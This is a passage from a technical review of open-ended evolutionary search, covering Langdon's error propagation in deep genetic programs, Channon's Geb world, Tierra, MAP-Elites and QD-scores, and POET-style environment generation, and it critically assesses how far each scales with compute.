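He measured it on programs evolved to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, which are whole numbers, so rounding can't hide a change. He ran populations of 50,000 for 1,000 generations, ten times, and took one tree from each run. The ten trees had 487,186 nodes in total. At every node, on each of the 20 tests, he replaced the node's value with a random integer and let the rest of the program finish. Of these 9,743,720 injected errors, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to the value instead had almost the same effect.

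Most errors that changed an output were within a few levels of the root. Depending on the tree, the share of errors that survived d levels was between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5), so each level removed 18% to 28% of the remaining errors. The table shows what these two rates imply.

| Levels to cross | Surviving at e^(−d/5) | Surviving at e^(−d/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 19% |
| 10 | 14% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.13% |
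| 50 | 0.005% | 0.000006% |

Nine of the ten trees were more than 150 levels deep. In the shallowest, with 33 levels and 771 nodes, 7.5% of the positions could affect at least one output, compared with 0.12% in the largest, which had 131,159 nodes.

Langdon argues that information loss makes this effect common to all deep computation, and he has also found it in floating-point programs. But the figure of 99.7% comes from trees that had survived 1,000 generations of selection, which itself favours programs that crossover can't easily damage. The effect also depended on the details of the problem. When an error disappeared at the same node on all 20 tests, the node was a multiplication by zero in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, it was a special function that looks up the program's earlier answers, and the error usually disappeared because the function had returned its default value.

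The general argument shows that a deterministic program can't create information, but it doesn't establish how much each step destroys. In Langdon's linear programs for the Mackey-Glass series, almost all instructions moved information between registers without losing any, yet long, fit programs were still typically robust to crossover and mutation. The choice of representation may therefore affect where the loss occurs, and an exponential rate from Fibonacci trees doesn't hold for every kind of program.

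### How the same effect stalls the search

This insensitivity protects a good program, because most of its children work as well as it does, but it handicaps the search. Selection can act only on differences in score, so when changes never reach the output, a useful first step towards a better program is no more likely to survive than a useless one. Search in this region is much like search on the Needle function, where every string except the optimum scores zero. Langdon concludes that most single changes made more than five to seven levels of nesting deep have no visible effect.

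The effect's one practical benefit is that it made the largest runs feasible. In *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (2022), Langdon describes an evaluator that starts at the point of change and works towards the root, comparing the child's values with its parent's. As soon as the values match on all tests, it stops and gives the child its parent's score. In populations of huge, similar trees, this avoids more than 99% of the operations. The trillion instructions per second in the title includes these skipped instructions. Much of the saving comes from children that score the same as their parents and so give selection no new difference to act on.

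Langdon argues that if tests are independent and equally effective, their combined effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of their number. The exponential decay may explain this, since with n tests, the expected number that detect a change d levels down is about n × e^(−d/k), where k is between 3 and 5 in the Fibonacci trees. Ten times as many tests would therefore give the same expected number of detections 2.3k levels deeper, or about 7 to 12 levels. The Fibonacci tests would do worse than this, because errors behaved almost identically on all of them.

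A designer could instead restrict crossover and mutation to code near the root. Langdon objects that only a thin layer of the program could then adapt, leaving the large mass of code beneath it fixed. He proposes building large programs from many shallow modules, arranged side by side in an open structure like a sponge or a lung, so that most of the code is close to inputs and outputs. He illustrates this with 1,300 small programs. Software engineers similarly test each unit of a program separately, close to where an error might be.

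This design has been proposed but not shown to solve the problem. It still needs a useful test for each module, or a way to work out which module is responsible when the whole program improves. If the modules feed one another in a long chain, the program becomes deep again.

### Whether smaller errors amount to greater ability

The polynomial runs show that a search can keep lowering its error for thousands of generations. But the number of improvements is a poor measure of how much the programs improved, because a thousand improvements may add up to very little. In 2019 Langdon and Banzhaf fitted power laws to the growth of the programs but not to the decline of the error, so they did no test comparable to the one that favoured Lenski's power law over the hyperbola.

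The benchmark usually counts a program as successful if it is within 0.01 of the target at every point, so reducing the error further makes no difference by that standard. Most runs also did not converge on the formula. Of the ten runs with 4,000 programs, one reached an error of about 10^−9, which is close to the rounding error of the arithmetic. The other nine made hundreds or thousands of improvements and ended with errors between 0.00003 and 0.0007. They were refining large approximations, although 15 nodes would have been enough for an essentially perfect answer.

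The 48 points were also the same in every generation. A program with millions of nodes can fit those points more closely without getting closer to the polynomial between them, let alone outside the interval. Showing that the late improvements made the programs better at the task would require testing the best programs from successive generations on points that selection never used.

While the score is flat, a search may also be accumulating changes that make a later advance more likely. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) restart a search many times from saved generations of one run, with different random numbers, and count how often it solves the problem. In their genetic programming example, the chance of eventual success sometimes rose when the population's fitness did not.

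Biologists first used such replays on Lenski's bacteria. The medium contains citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food in these conditions, and one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on it. Replays from frozen samples showed that a series of earlier mutations had made this increasingly likely. Gaining a new food source is a different kind of improvement from growing slightly faster on glucose. The polynomial task had no comparable unused resource, and its fitness function rewarded only a smaller error at the same 48 points.

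## Geb, a simulated world without a fitness function

Langdon and Banzhaf's programs could improve only towards a target chosen beforehand. Alastair Channon, now at Keele University, built a simulated world called Geb to study evolution without a target. Agents in Geb move, fight and reproduce, and no evaluator scores them. Researchers therefore need another measure to tell whether evolution keeps going and whether more compute helps.

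### How the agents live

*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes the original version of Geb. The world is a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges join. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population can't exceed 400. A neural network controls each agent. Its inputs are the outputs of nearby agents' networks, and its own outputs trigger five actions: reproducing with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward.

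An agent's genome is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing its neural network. The network begins with three neurons. At each time step the rules may change a neuron, remove it or add another beside it, up to a limit of 20 neurons. When two agents reproduce, the child receives a mixture of their genomes with one bit flipped. The child appears in the square beyond the second parent, or replaces that parent if that square is occupied.

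Every run starts with a one-bit genome in each square. The first species to dominate always turned in circles while trying to kill and reproduce. Its members' outputs matched one another's inputs, so they kept each other active. Other agents then evolved that turned towards the circling ones and attacked them. Channon could not work out what most of the later networks did.

Geb therefore has no specified objective. A gene spreads if the agents that carry it leave more descendants, and whether they do depends on the other agents alive at the time. In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Channon and Damper argue that purely artificial selection, as in an ordinary genetic algorithm, can't sustain the evolution of ever more complex behaviour. A population can stop improving once it reaches a fixed target, whereas evolving rivals keep changing what it takes to survive. Selection for persistence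 might also produce agents with goals that nobody wrote down, but Geb's networks are too hard to interpret to tell whether this happened.

Without a score, nothing preserves the best agents either. In one run, members of the only surviving species no longer reproduced or moved forward, and only turned and tried to kill. When Channon introduced a few agents from other runs, those agents quickly displaced the species.

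### Measuring evolution without a score

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a way to measure evolution from records of what exists and when. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives every component of a system a counter that rises by one for each time step in which the component exists. A component may be a gene, a whole genome or a family of species. The total evolutionary activity is the sum of the counters of all components now present. If three genes have existed for 50, 30 and 10 steps, the total is 90 and the mean is 30. If the oldest gene then disappears, the total drops to 40. A separate statistic, new activity, tracks components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

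Useless genes can also persist by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same times but to individuals picked at random. They then sort systems into three classes:

- Class 1 has no adaptive activity.
- Class 2 keeps producing new adaptations, but its total activity stays bounded.
- Class 3 keeps producing new adaptations, and its total activity grows without bound.

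The fossil record fell into class 3. Echo, a simulated ecology by John Holland, lacked the unbounded growth.

Geb passed this test in a typical run of six million time steps and more than 580 million reproductions. Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. Over a long run, the shadow drifts until it no longer resembles the real population, and a single gene that never dies out can keep raising the mean activity forever. He reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A gene gained a point if it survived in the real population but not in the shadow, and lost a point in the opposite case. He also required the median activity to grow, so that a few very old genes could not determine the result.

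Geb passed this stricter test too, although five of the 20 runs did not follow the pattern. Three of the five came close to extinction, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small population. Stout and Spector tried to get deliberately unlifelike systems to pass the stricter test, and none did.

"Unbounded" is too strong a word for Geb's results. The number of different genes in use stayed bounded, and total activity grew because genes lasted longer. Selection was evidently still preserving useful genes and adding new ones after millions of steps, but this doesn't show that the agents were becoming more complex or capable.

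Few other artificial worlds get even this far. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, ran a world of predators and prey 20 times for two million steps. Total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs, but none passed once the shadow was taken into account. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and suggest that counting individuals or species instead of genes might change the result.

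### Raising two limits at once

No computer can hold an unlimited number of genes, so complexity in an artificial world must have a ceiling. David Ackley calls a system indefinitely scalable if more resources always raise the ceiling on the measured quantity. No finite experiment can prove that this always happens, so Channon recommends stating how far anyone has tested it.

Channon tested it in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). He set the length of the world, which limits the population, to 10, 20, 40 or 80, and the maximum number of neurons per agent to 20, 40, 80 or 160. He ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times, with billions of reproductions per run. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that take part in building its network. For each combination, he averaged the complexity of the most complex agent in the population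 over the 20 runs and over time steps two million to three million.

Complexity levelled off when Channon raised either limit alone, but kept growing across the whole range when he raised both together. The formula he fitted explains the difference. Complexity depends on the logarithm of LM/(L + M), where L is the world length and M is the neuron limit. The fraction is always less than the smaller of L and M. For L = 10 and M = 20, it is 6.7. Even an unlimited number of neurons would raise it only to 10, but doubling both limits raises it to 13.3, and each further doubling of both doubles it again.

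Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), gives the fitted line for the case where the neuron limit is twice the world length:

Complexity = 10.17 + 1.87 log₂(s)

Here s is the scale, with s = 1 for a world of length 10 and a limit of 20 neurons. Each doubling of both the world length and the neuron limit adds fewer than two genes. The first four rows of the table are settings that Channon ran, and the last two extrapolate the line.

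| Scale | World length | Maximum population | Neuron limit | Genes in the most complex agent (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 1,600 | 80 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 80 | 6,400 | 160 | 15.8 |
| 2,790 | 27,900 | 780 million | 55,800 | 31.5 |
| 8 million | 80 million | 6.4 × 10^15 | 160 million | 53.0 |

The fifth row shows what doubling the complexity of the largest runs would take. Going from 15.8 genes to 31.5 requires about 8.4 further doublings of both limits (15.8/1.87). That makes the world about 350 times as long and the population about 120,000 times as large, with up to 350 times as many neurons per agent. If compute grows with the total number of neurons, each time step would need about 42 million times as much. The next doubling, to 63 genes, would multiply the world's length by about 120,000, the square of 350.

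The last row is Channon's own thought experiment. He compares its 53 genes with the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes of a roundworm, a mouse or a human, although genes in Geb are much simpler. He also points out that logarithmic growth could be consistent with life on Earth, which has at least 4 × 10^30 bacteria and other single-celled prokaryotes.

Chance could produce some of the growth that Channon measured. A larger population tends to have a higher maximum, just as the best of n random samples improves with n, and a higher neuron limit leaves more room for useless genes to accumulate. Channon rules out each explanation because complexity levelled off when he raised either limit alone. But the two effects could still combine, with more neurons allowing more random variation and more agents supplying more extreme cases of it. Repeating the experiment with random selection would test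 this.

### Tierra, where programs grew but complexity did not

Tom Ray's Tierra is an older world in which the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured their complexity as information. Each position in a Tierran program can hold any of 32 instructions. If an 80-instruction program has 32^20 variants that behave identically, 20 of its positions are effectively free to vary, and its complexity is 60 instructions. Bloat therefore makes a program longer but not more complex.

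Standish set Tierra to allocate processor time in proportion to program length, so long programs were not at a disadvantage. Over a run of six billion executed instructions, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but Standish found no increase in complexity. The initial 80-instruction program had a complexity of about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion executed instructions had a complexity of about 34.

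Tierra thus lacked the growth that Channon found in Geb, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Channon counted active genes, a cruder measure than Standish's, and nobody has applied Standish's measure to Geb. Standish also examined only one run, which he said was not especially long, and did not vary the size of the world. Measuring more runs would have taken a lot of computing, since the full calculation for this one took nearly eight years of processor time.

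### Larger worlds since 2019

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* cites Channon's experiment as evidence that limited compute holds artificial life back, and proposes worlds designed for large parallel computers. If other worlds scale as Geb does, such computers would help less than one might hope. In Geb, a thousandfold increase in compute would add only about six genes, assuming compute grows with the total number of neurons.

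*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger world, also without rewards. Its agents gather food and water and, in some experiments, attack one another. Populations exceeded 60,000, and the grids ranged from 64 by 64 squares to 1,024 by 1,024. A run of two million steps on the largest grid took about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. Some behaviours appeared only in sufficiently large worlds, and long trips inland for food evolved more reliably in larger worlds.

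These results show that scale can change what evolves, but not how fast complexity grows. Bejjani and colleagues measured behaviour, and in their main experiments they enlarged the world without enlarging each agent's network. In Geb, raising only one limit led to a ceiling.

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports evolutionary activity for worlds of six sizes and runs of seven lengths. Flow-Lenia is a continuous system related to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid change according to their neighbours. Total activity grew with both world size and run length, but activity per cell and per time step, and therefore per unit of compute, generally fell.

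Removing the fitness function also doesn't guarantee that evolution keeps going. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) describes a related simulated world of 512 by 1,024 cells with no explicit score. Its patterns were diverse at first, but usually a few that expanded fast then took over.

### Novelty that surprises nobody

Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, raise a different objection. They accept that diversity and complexity don't level off in some artificial worlds, but argue that even these worlds don't keep surprising people. They call this kind of open-endedness trivial because the novelty is largely "more of the same". An extreme example would be a program that prints ever longer random strings, where every string is new but anyone who has seen a few knows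 what to expect from the rest.

The definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) requires an open-ended system to keep surprising an observer who is learning from it. Looser definitions may be too easy to satisfy. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) discusses a simple system that its creator, Hintze, said met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution.

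The activity statistics can't settle this objection for Geb, because they measure how long genes last, not what the agents do. A gene that makes agents turn slightly faster could count for as much as one that gives them a new way to hunt. Channon has reported agents following, fleeing and mimicking, but he can't identify new behaviours much beyond the early stages. He recommends building worlds in which people can see directly what has evolved.

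Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, don't reply directly to the objection, but their summary of Channon's article describes the most significant challenge as finding a higher order of growth. That means complexity that rises faster with resources than Geb's, which rises logarithmically. Faster growth would help, because a world that gains only two genes each time its limits double is unlikely to surprise anyone for long. But the extra genes could still produce more of the same, even if their number rose faster.

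The two approaches that the editorial calls promising address the objection better. One is evolution that improves a population's capacity to evolve. The other is a series of major transitions that would produce new kinds of individual, as the step from single cells to multicellular organisms did. Guttenberg and colleagues list the failure to form new kinds of individual among the main barriers to open-endedness. Channon expects designers to build in some of the transitions that occurred in nature, because no computer could simulate the whole path from hydrogen and helium to life. Designers can also make the world generate new challenges of graded difficulty.

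## MAP-Elites and POET, searches that collect varied solutions

Most evolutionary searches favour the candidates with the best scores, so the population soon consists of variants of a few good designs. Geb avoided this by having no score. MAP-Elites, the most widely used form of quality-diversity search, keeps the score but compares each candidate only with others that behave similarly. POET also varies the problems, generating new obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them.

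### One winner per cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain the method with the example of robot design. The user chooses a fitness function, such as speed, and a few features in which the robots should differ, such as height and weight. The program divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. It generates some random robots, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight. It then repeats three steps:

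1. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of the robot in it.
2. Measure the speed, height and weight of the copy.
3. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, and otherwise discard it.

The table follows a search with four cells: short or tall, and light or heavy.

| Step | Parent | Child | Result | Sum of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | One short, light robot (speed 3) and one short, heavy robot (speed 4) | 7 |
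| 1 | Short, heavy, speed 4 | Tall, heavy, speed 1 | Child fills an empty cell | 8 |
| 2 | Short, light, speed 3 | Short, light, speed 2 | Search discards the child | 8 |
| 3 | Tall, heavy, speed 1 | Short, heavy, speed 6 | Child replaces the robot with speed 4 | 10 |

The fastest robot descends from the slowest, so a search that kept only the best robot overall would have discarded the tall robot in step 1 and missed this route to the fastest one. Researchers call such intermediate designs "stepping stones" and call the move from one cell to another "goal switching". Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each worked on a single cell. They also reported good results of their own, but described them as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

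Some cells may stay empty forever, either because physical laws rule out a robot of a certain height and weight or because the search fails to find one that is possible.

### A score with a ceiling

Researchers usually measure progress with the QD-score. *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (Lim, Grillotti and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the sum of the fitness values of all solutions in the grid, assuming no fitness is negative. The score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves the solution in a filled one. The last column of the table above is a QD-score.

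The score has a maximum whenever fitness does, as in a grid of 1,000 cells where no solution can have a fitness above 10.

| Filled cells | Average fitness | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 900 | 4 | 3,600 |
| 900 | 8 | 7,200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

No amount of compute can raise the score above 10,000. If 100 of the cells are impossible to fill, the limit is 9,000, and a search that has reached 7,200 can raise its score by at most 25%. A plateau in the QD-score may therefore mean only that the grid is nearly full of good solutions. The first two rows also show that a few excellent solutions can produce the same score as many mediocre ones.

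Users can raise the ceiling by making the grid finer. Splitting each cell into ten lifts the limit to 100,000 without making any robot faster. Mouret and Clune describe a version that starts with large cells and subdivides them during the run. This gives the search more cells to fill, but the new cells separate robots by smaller and smaller differences. The user also chose the features in advance, so differences in any other feature don't count.

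### What larger batches change

MAP-Elites often needs millions of evaluations, which used to take days on ordinary processors when each evaluation required a physics simulation. Lim and colleagues moved the whole search onto a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of robots at once. To use it fully, the search has to make and test a large batch of children before it updates the grid. The concern was that larger batches would hurt the results, because a fixed number of evaluations would then allow fewer rounds of building on earlier discoveries.

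They tested this on six tasks with batch sizes from 256 to 131,072. Two tasks were standard mathematical functions of 100 variables, with 20 million evaluations per run. In the other four, neural networks controlled simulated walking robots, with 5 million evaluations per run. In one of these, a four-legged "ant" learned to move in every direction, and its possible final positions were divided into a 100 by 100 grid.

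On the robot tasks, the search runs for 19,532 rounds with a batch size of 256 but only 39 with a batch size of 131,072. Lim and colleagues ran each setting ten times and found no statistically significant difference in the final QD-score. Searches with larger batches tended to improve more slowly per evaluation but caught up by the end.

The first of the 39 rounds consists of random networks, so at most 38 successive modifications separate any final controller from a random ancestor. Long lines of descent were evidently unnecessary here. This fits Langdon and Banzhaf's polynomial runs, in which large populations beat small ones that evolved for longer. But MAP-Elites needs more than one round, because using the whole budget on a single batch would reduce it to random sampling.

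A million evaluations of the ant took 69 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Two common Python programs took 6,509 and 7,234 seconds on 32 processor cores, and an optimised C++ program took 1,243. The A100 run was about 100 times faster than the Python programs but only 18 times faster than the C++ one. The slower programs also used different simulators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

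This saving has a limit too. The A100 reached its maximum of about 30,000 evaluations per second at a batch of 65,536, and an older RTX 2080 reached its maximum of about 11,000 at a batch of 8,192. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured how long a search took to reach 95% of its final score. The time stayed level or fell as they raised the number of evaluations per generation from 256 to 4,096. At 16,384, the time rose in all three tasks that needed a simulator, because the processor could no longer run the extra evaluations in parallel.

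Parallel hardware therefore produces the same collection of solutions sooner. Lim and colleagues kept the number of evaluations fixed within each task, so their comparison of batch sizes doesn't show how much ten times as many evaluations would improve the collection. A laboratory could use the saved time to search for longer, but the ceiling on the QD-score would still apply.

Flageat and Cully also found that the score can mislead when evaluations are noisy. A robot that starts from a slightly different position may perform differently each time, and MAP-Elites keeps solutions that scored well once by luck. So they tested every solution in the final grid another 512 times and used the median results. On these corrected scores, MAP-Elites did worse in a noisy walking task than a method that generated random controllers and kept the best in each cell, so some of its apparent progress had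 come from lucky measurements.

### Better uses for the evaluations

Random mutations rarely improve a neural network with thousands of weights. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) replaces them with 32 evolution strategies that run in parallel. Some search for higher fitness and others for new behaviour. Each tests 512 perturbations before it takes a step, for a total of 16,384 evaluations per generation.

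With the same number of evaluations per generation, this method, MEMES, did about as well as ordinary MAP-Elites on a six-legged robot, but it was the only method tested that succeeded on a harder task, in which an ant must walk around a trap that blocks the direct path. Using more than 512 perturbations per strategy brought little further benefit in many of the experiments. The extra compute was more useful for running several strategies at once.

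Other researchers add policy gradients, which use the rewards at each moment of a trial to decide how to change the network's weights. Most such methods train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and guides the changes to all the controllers. A critic learns over many successive rounds, so it learns less well when larger batches leave fewer rounds. *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2025) introduced ASCII-ME, a method without a critic.

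ASCII-ME alters a controller by comparing it with another that the search has recently tested. At each time step, it checks which of the two earned more reward from that point on. It shifts the first controller's action towards the other's if the other did better, or slightly away if the other did worse. It then calculates the weight changes that would produce the new actions. Several safeguards weaken or cancel changes based on doubtful comparisons. Ordinary mutation still produces half of the children.

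With a budget of one million evaluations, ASCII-ME's final score varied by about 2% across batch sizes, and that of ordinary MAP-Elites by 3%. The two methods with a critic varied by 8% and 13%, generally because they did worse with larger batches. On two of the five tasks, ASCII-ME scored on average 25% higher than the leading critic-based method and ran five times as fast. The critic-based method did better on a walking ant, and it overtook ASCII-ME late in the runs on the tasks that reward movement in every direction. By then ASCII-ME had filled every cell in those grids and could improve only by raising fitness within cells. ASCII-ME's speed advantage also shrank as batches grew.

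In more recent work, language models write the candidates. *EliteReplay* (2026) describes a search for varied solutions to 1,000 questions, with the solutions then used to train a language model. The number of filled cells rose from 1,132 after the initial sampling to 2,708 after eight rounds of mutation. When each method had 72,000 attempts, pairs of solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with MAP-Elites and 45.5% with plain sampling.

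Dropping the fixed grid removes the limit on the number of entries, but their variety can still level off. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model evolves recommendations and decides whether each is new enough to keep. The collection kept growing throughout the runs, but the average difference between its members changed little after about 100 evaluations. Later entries were distinct ideas within a region the collection already covered.

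### Inventing the obstacle courses

Even a perfect MAP-Elites search eventually has nothing left to find, because the task stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* by evolving the tasks together with the agents that solve them. They pointed out that such a search can stagnate if the tasks stop becoming more complex or the agents get stuck on solvable tasks.

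POET's agents are two-legged walkers in a flat, two-dimensional world, each controlled by a neural network. Its environments are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground. The search begins with an easy course and an untrained walker, and then repeats three processes:

- **New courses.** At regular intervals, POET makes random changes to courses whose walkers already do well. It rejects any new course that is too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and adds the most novel of the rest. Once the population is full, each new course pushes the oldest active one into an archive.
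- **Training.** An evolution strategy keeps improving each walker on its own course.
- **Transfer.** POET periodically tests walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from elsewhere does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over.

An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, evolved mazes together with maze-solvers and accepted a maze only if some current solver could get through it. POET also accepts courses that no walker can complete yet, if one seems likely to learn to, which lets difficulty rise faster.

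Transfer matters because nobody knows in advance which course will produce a useful skill. A walker that learns to lift its feet high on a course with stumps may do better on rough ground than one trained only on rough ground. Wang and colleagues found that POET needed transfers to solve its harder courses.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) improved how the search judges whether a course is novel. The original POET compared measurements its designers had chosen, such as stump height. Enhanced POET runs all current and archived walkers on a course, ranks them, and counts the course as novel if the ranking is unusual.

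Suppose three walkers finish first, second and third on flat ground. The program records these ranks as 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course with stumps, the walker that came third wins because it holds one leg high, and the walker that came first finishes last, so the ranks are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two lists is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A slightly bumpier course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero from flat ground, so it adds nothing new by this measure.

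This measure works for any kind of environment, but on the original type of course it needed about 82% more computation to reach the same variety and difficulty. The group cut computation by about 20% by making transfers stricter, so that an incoming agent had to beat the current agent's five most recent scores both immediately and after one step of training.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether POET's roundabout route was necessary. They took three difficult courses from each of five runs, one solved early, one midway and one late. They then tried to train walkers directly on each of these 15 courses, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. They also tried a curriculum that started with flat ground and gradually changed it into the target course. Both approaches could solve the early courses, but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

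These results are good evidence that the intermediate courses helped. But every target was a course that POET had already solved, which guaranteed POET a perfect record. The experiment doesn't show that POET would do as well on difficult courses that someone else had chosen.

### Counting new courses that walkers solve

A search that creates its own problems has no fixed test of progress. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker the run has produced so far, and if some walker eventually solves it. For example, if a search creates ten courses, seven meet the difficulty condition and walkers later solve five of those seven, ANNECS rises by five.

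ANNECS can never fall, so the important feature of the curve is its slope. A straight, rising line means the search keeps finding and solving new courses at a constant rate, and a flat line means it has stopped. The count doesn't measure how much harder the courses become or whether the walkers' skills are useful for anything else. A steady rise therefore differs from the growth in Geb, which was in the complexity of individual agents.

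The original POET kept pace with the enhanced version at first, but its count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. A small set of numbers described each of its courses, including the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths and the roughness of the ground. These numbers could describe only a few types of obstacle with regular shapes, so the search gradually ran out of new combinations.

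Enhanced POET generates each course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network starts with a very simple structure, which tends to produce flat or sloping ground, and mutations add neurons and connections. In principle, a large enough network can produce any landscape. With this representation, the count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 216,000 core-hours.

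Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing difficulty of the courses, because walkers need more training before they do well enough for POET to create new ones. They distinguish this from running out of possible courses, though both reduce the number of new results per hour of compute. They also expect the curve to flatten eventually, since a two-legged walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

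### Whether the walkers' brains were too small

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, suspected that Enhanced POET is also limited by the fixed structure of its walkers' networks. The courses can keep getting more complex, but each network keeps the same two layers of 40 neurons between input and output. The researchers argued that at some point such a network can't represent the skills a course requires.

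They replaced the evolution strategy with NEAT, which starts from networks with no hidden neurons and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Each course then had a population of networks instead of a single walker. To save computation, they cut the number of active courses from 40 to 20 in all the versions they compared.

In this setup, Enhanced POET with its usual networks slowed down after about 13,000 iterations. A version with two layers of 20 neurons solved far fewer courses. The best version with growing networks kept a steady pace and overtook the others in the second half of the experiment.

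| Search | How the courses are written | Active courses | Walkers' networks | ANNECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original POET | A few numbers | 40 | Fixed | Flat after about 20,000 iterations |
| Enhanced POET, 2020 | Neural network | 40 | Fixed | Slightly slower after 30,000, still rising at 60,000 |
| Enhanced POET, 2022 | Neural network | 20 | Fixed | Slower after about 13,000 |
| Growing networks, 2022 | Neural network | 20 | Growing | Steady to the end of the run |

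Nasir and colleagues concluded that the fixed size of the networks had caused the slowdown and that larger fixed networks would only delay it. The poor results of the smallest networks support this conclusion, but two other findings count against it. The most successful walkers had fewer neurons than those in the other versions for most of the experiment, which should not have happened if a lack of neurons had been the main obstacle. Another version added neurons much faster, yet its progress slowed slightly over time.

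The growing networks also had the advantages of a different training method, a more varied population on each course and far more evaluations. Each evaluation took less compute, but the whole search took about three times as long as Enhanced POET. The best version also transferred one group of similar networks at a time and kept the rest of the resident population, which preserved skills that a complete replacement could have wiped out. Versions with random transfers or none performed poorly. A better test would give a large fixed network the same training method and number of evaluations.

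Having more active courses may also postpone a slowdown, by giving the search a wider choice of stepping stones. For the same walker design, progress slowed after about 13,000 iterations with 20 active courses and after about 30,000 with 40. But these figures come from separate studies, and the second had only two runs of each version, which is too few to tell a real difference in slope from luck. Nasir and colleagues did no more because each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 CPU hours.

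They also offer some evidence that the walkers became more capable in general. They took the 20 latest courses from each of four versions and tested each version's walkers on the 60 courses from the other three. The best version with growing networks solved 90% of them. Walkers from late in a run also did better than early ones across the courses their own search had created. However, all of these courses were for the same two-legged body.

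### Environments written by language models

POET could only reshape the ground, but a language model can write the program for a new environment, including its rules. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used this to generate tasks for a simulated robot that can move, turn and jump. The language model takes some earlier tasks as input, both solved and unsolved, and proposes a new one in plain English. It then writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and the test of success. A language model also rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones or otherwise uninteresting.

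The robot trains on each accepted task by reinforcement learning, starting from a controller that has already solved a similar one. If the robot fails, the language model can simplify the task and try again. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, which helped it cross one that also had gaps. It failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms did not include pushing.

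The longest run that Faldor and colleagues describe lasted 200 iterations, but it involved no training. Training would have taken too long, so they assumed that the robot would solve every task. The resulting tasks ranged from kicking balls at moving targets to fetching objects from other rooms, but nobody knows how many of them a robot could have learned.

They also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they show in detail, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed six. For comparison, three of the searches that Nasir and colleagues tested each solved at least 80 courses in a run. Faldor and colleagues measured progress by adding a third condition to ANNECS, that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. This count kept rising "for as long as we could afford to run it", but 16 solved tasks are too few to show whether it would level off.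 The count also depends on automatic judgements that are sometimes wrong. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed 72.7% of the time with the program's verdict on whether the robot had succeeded.

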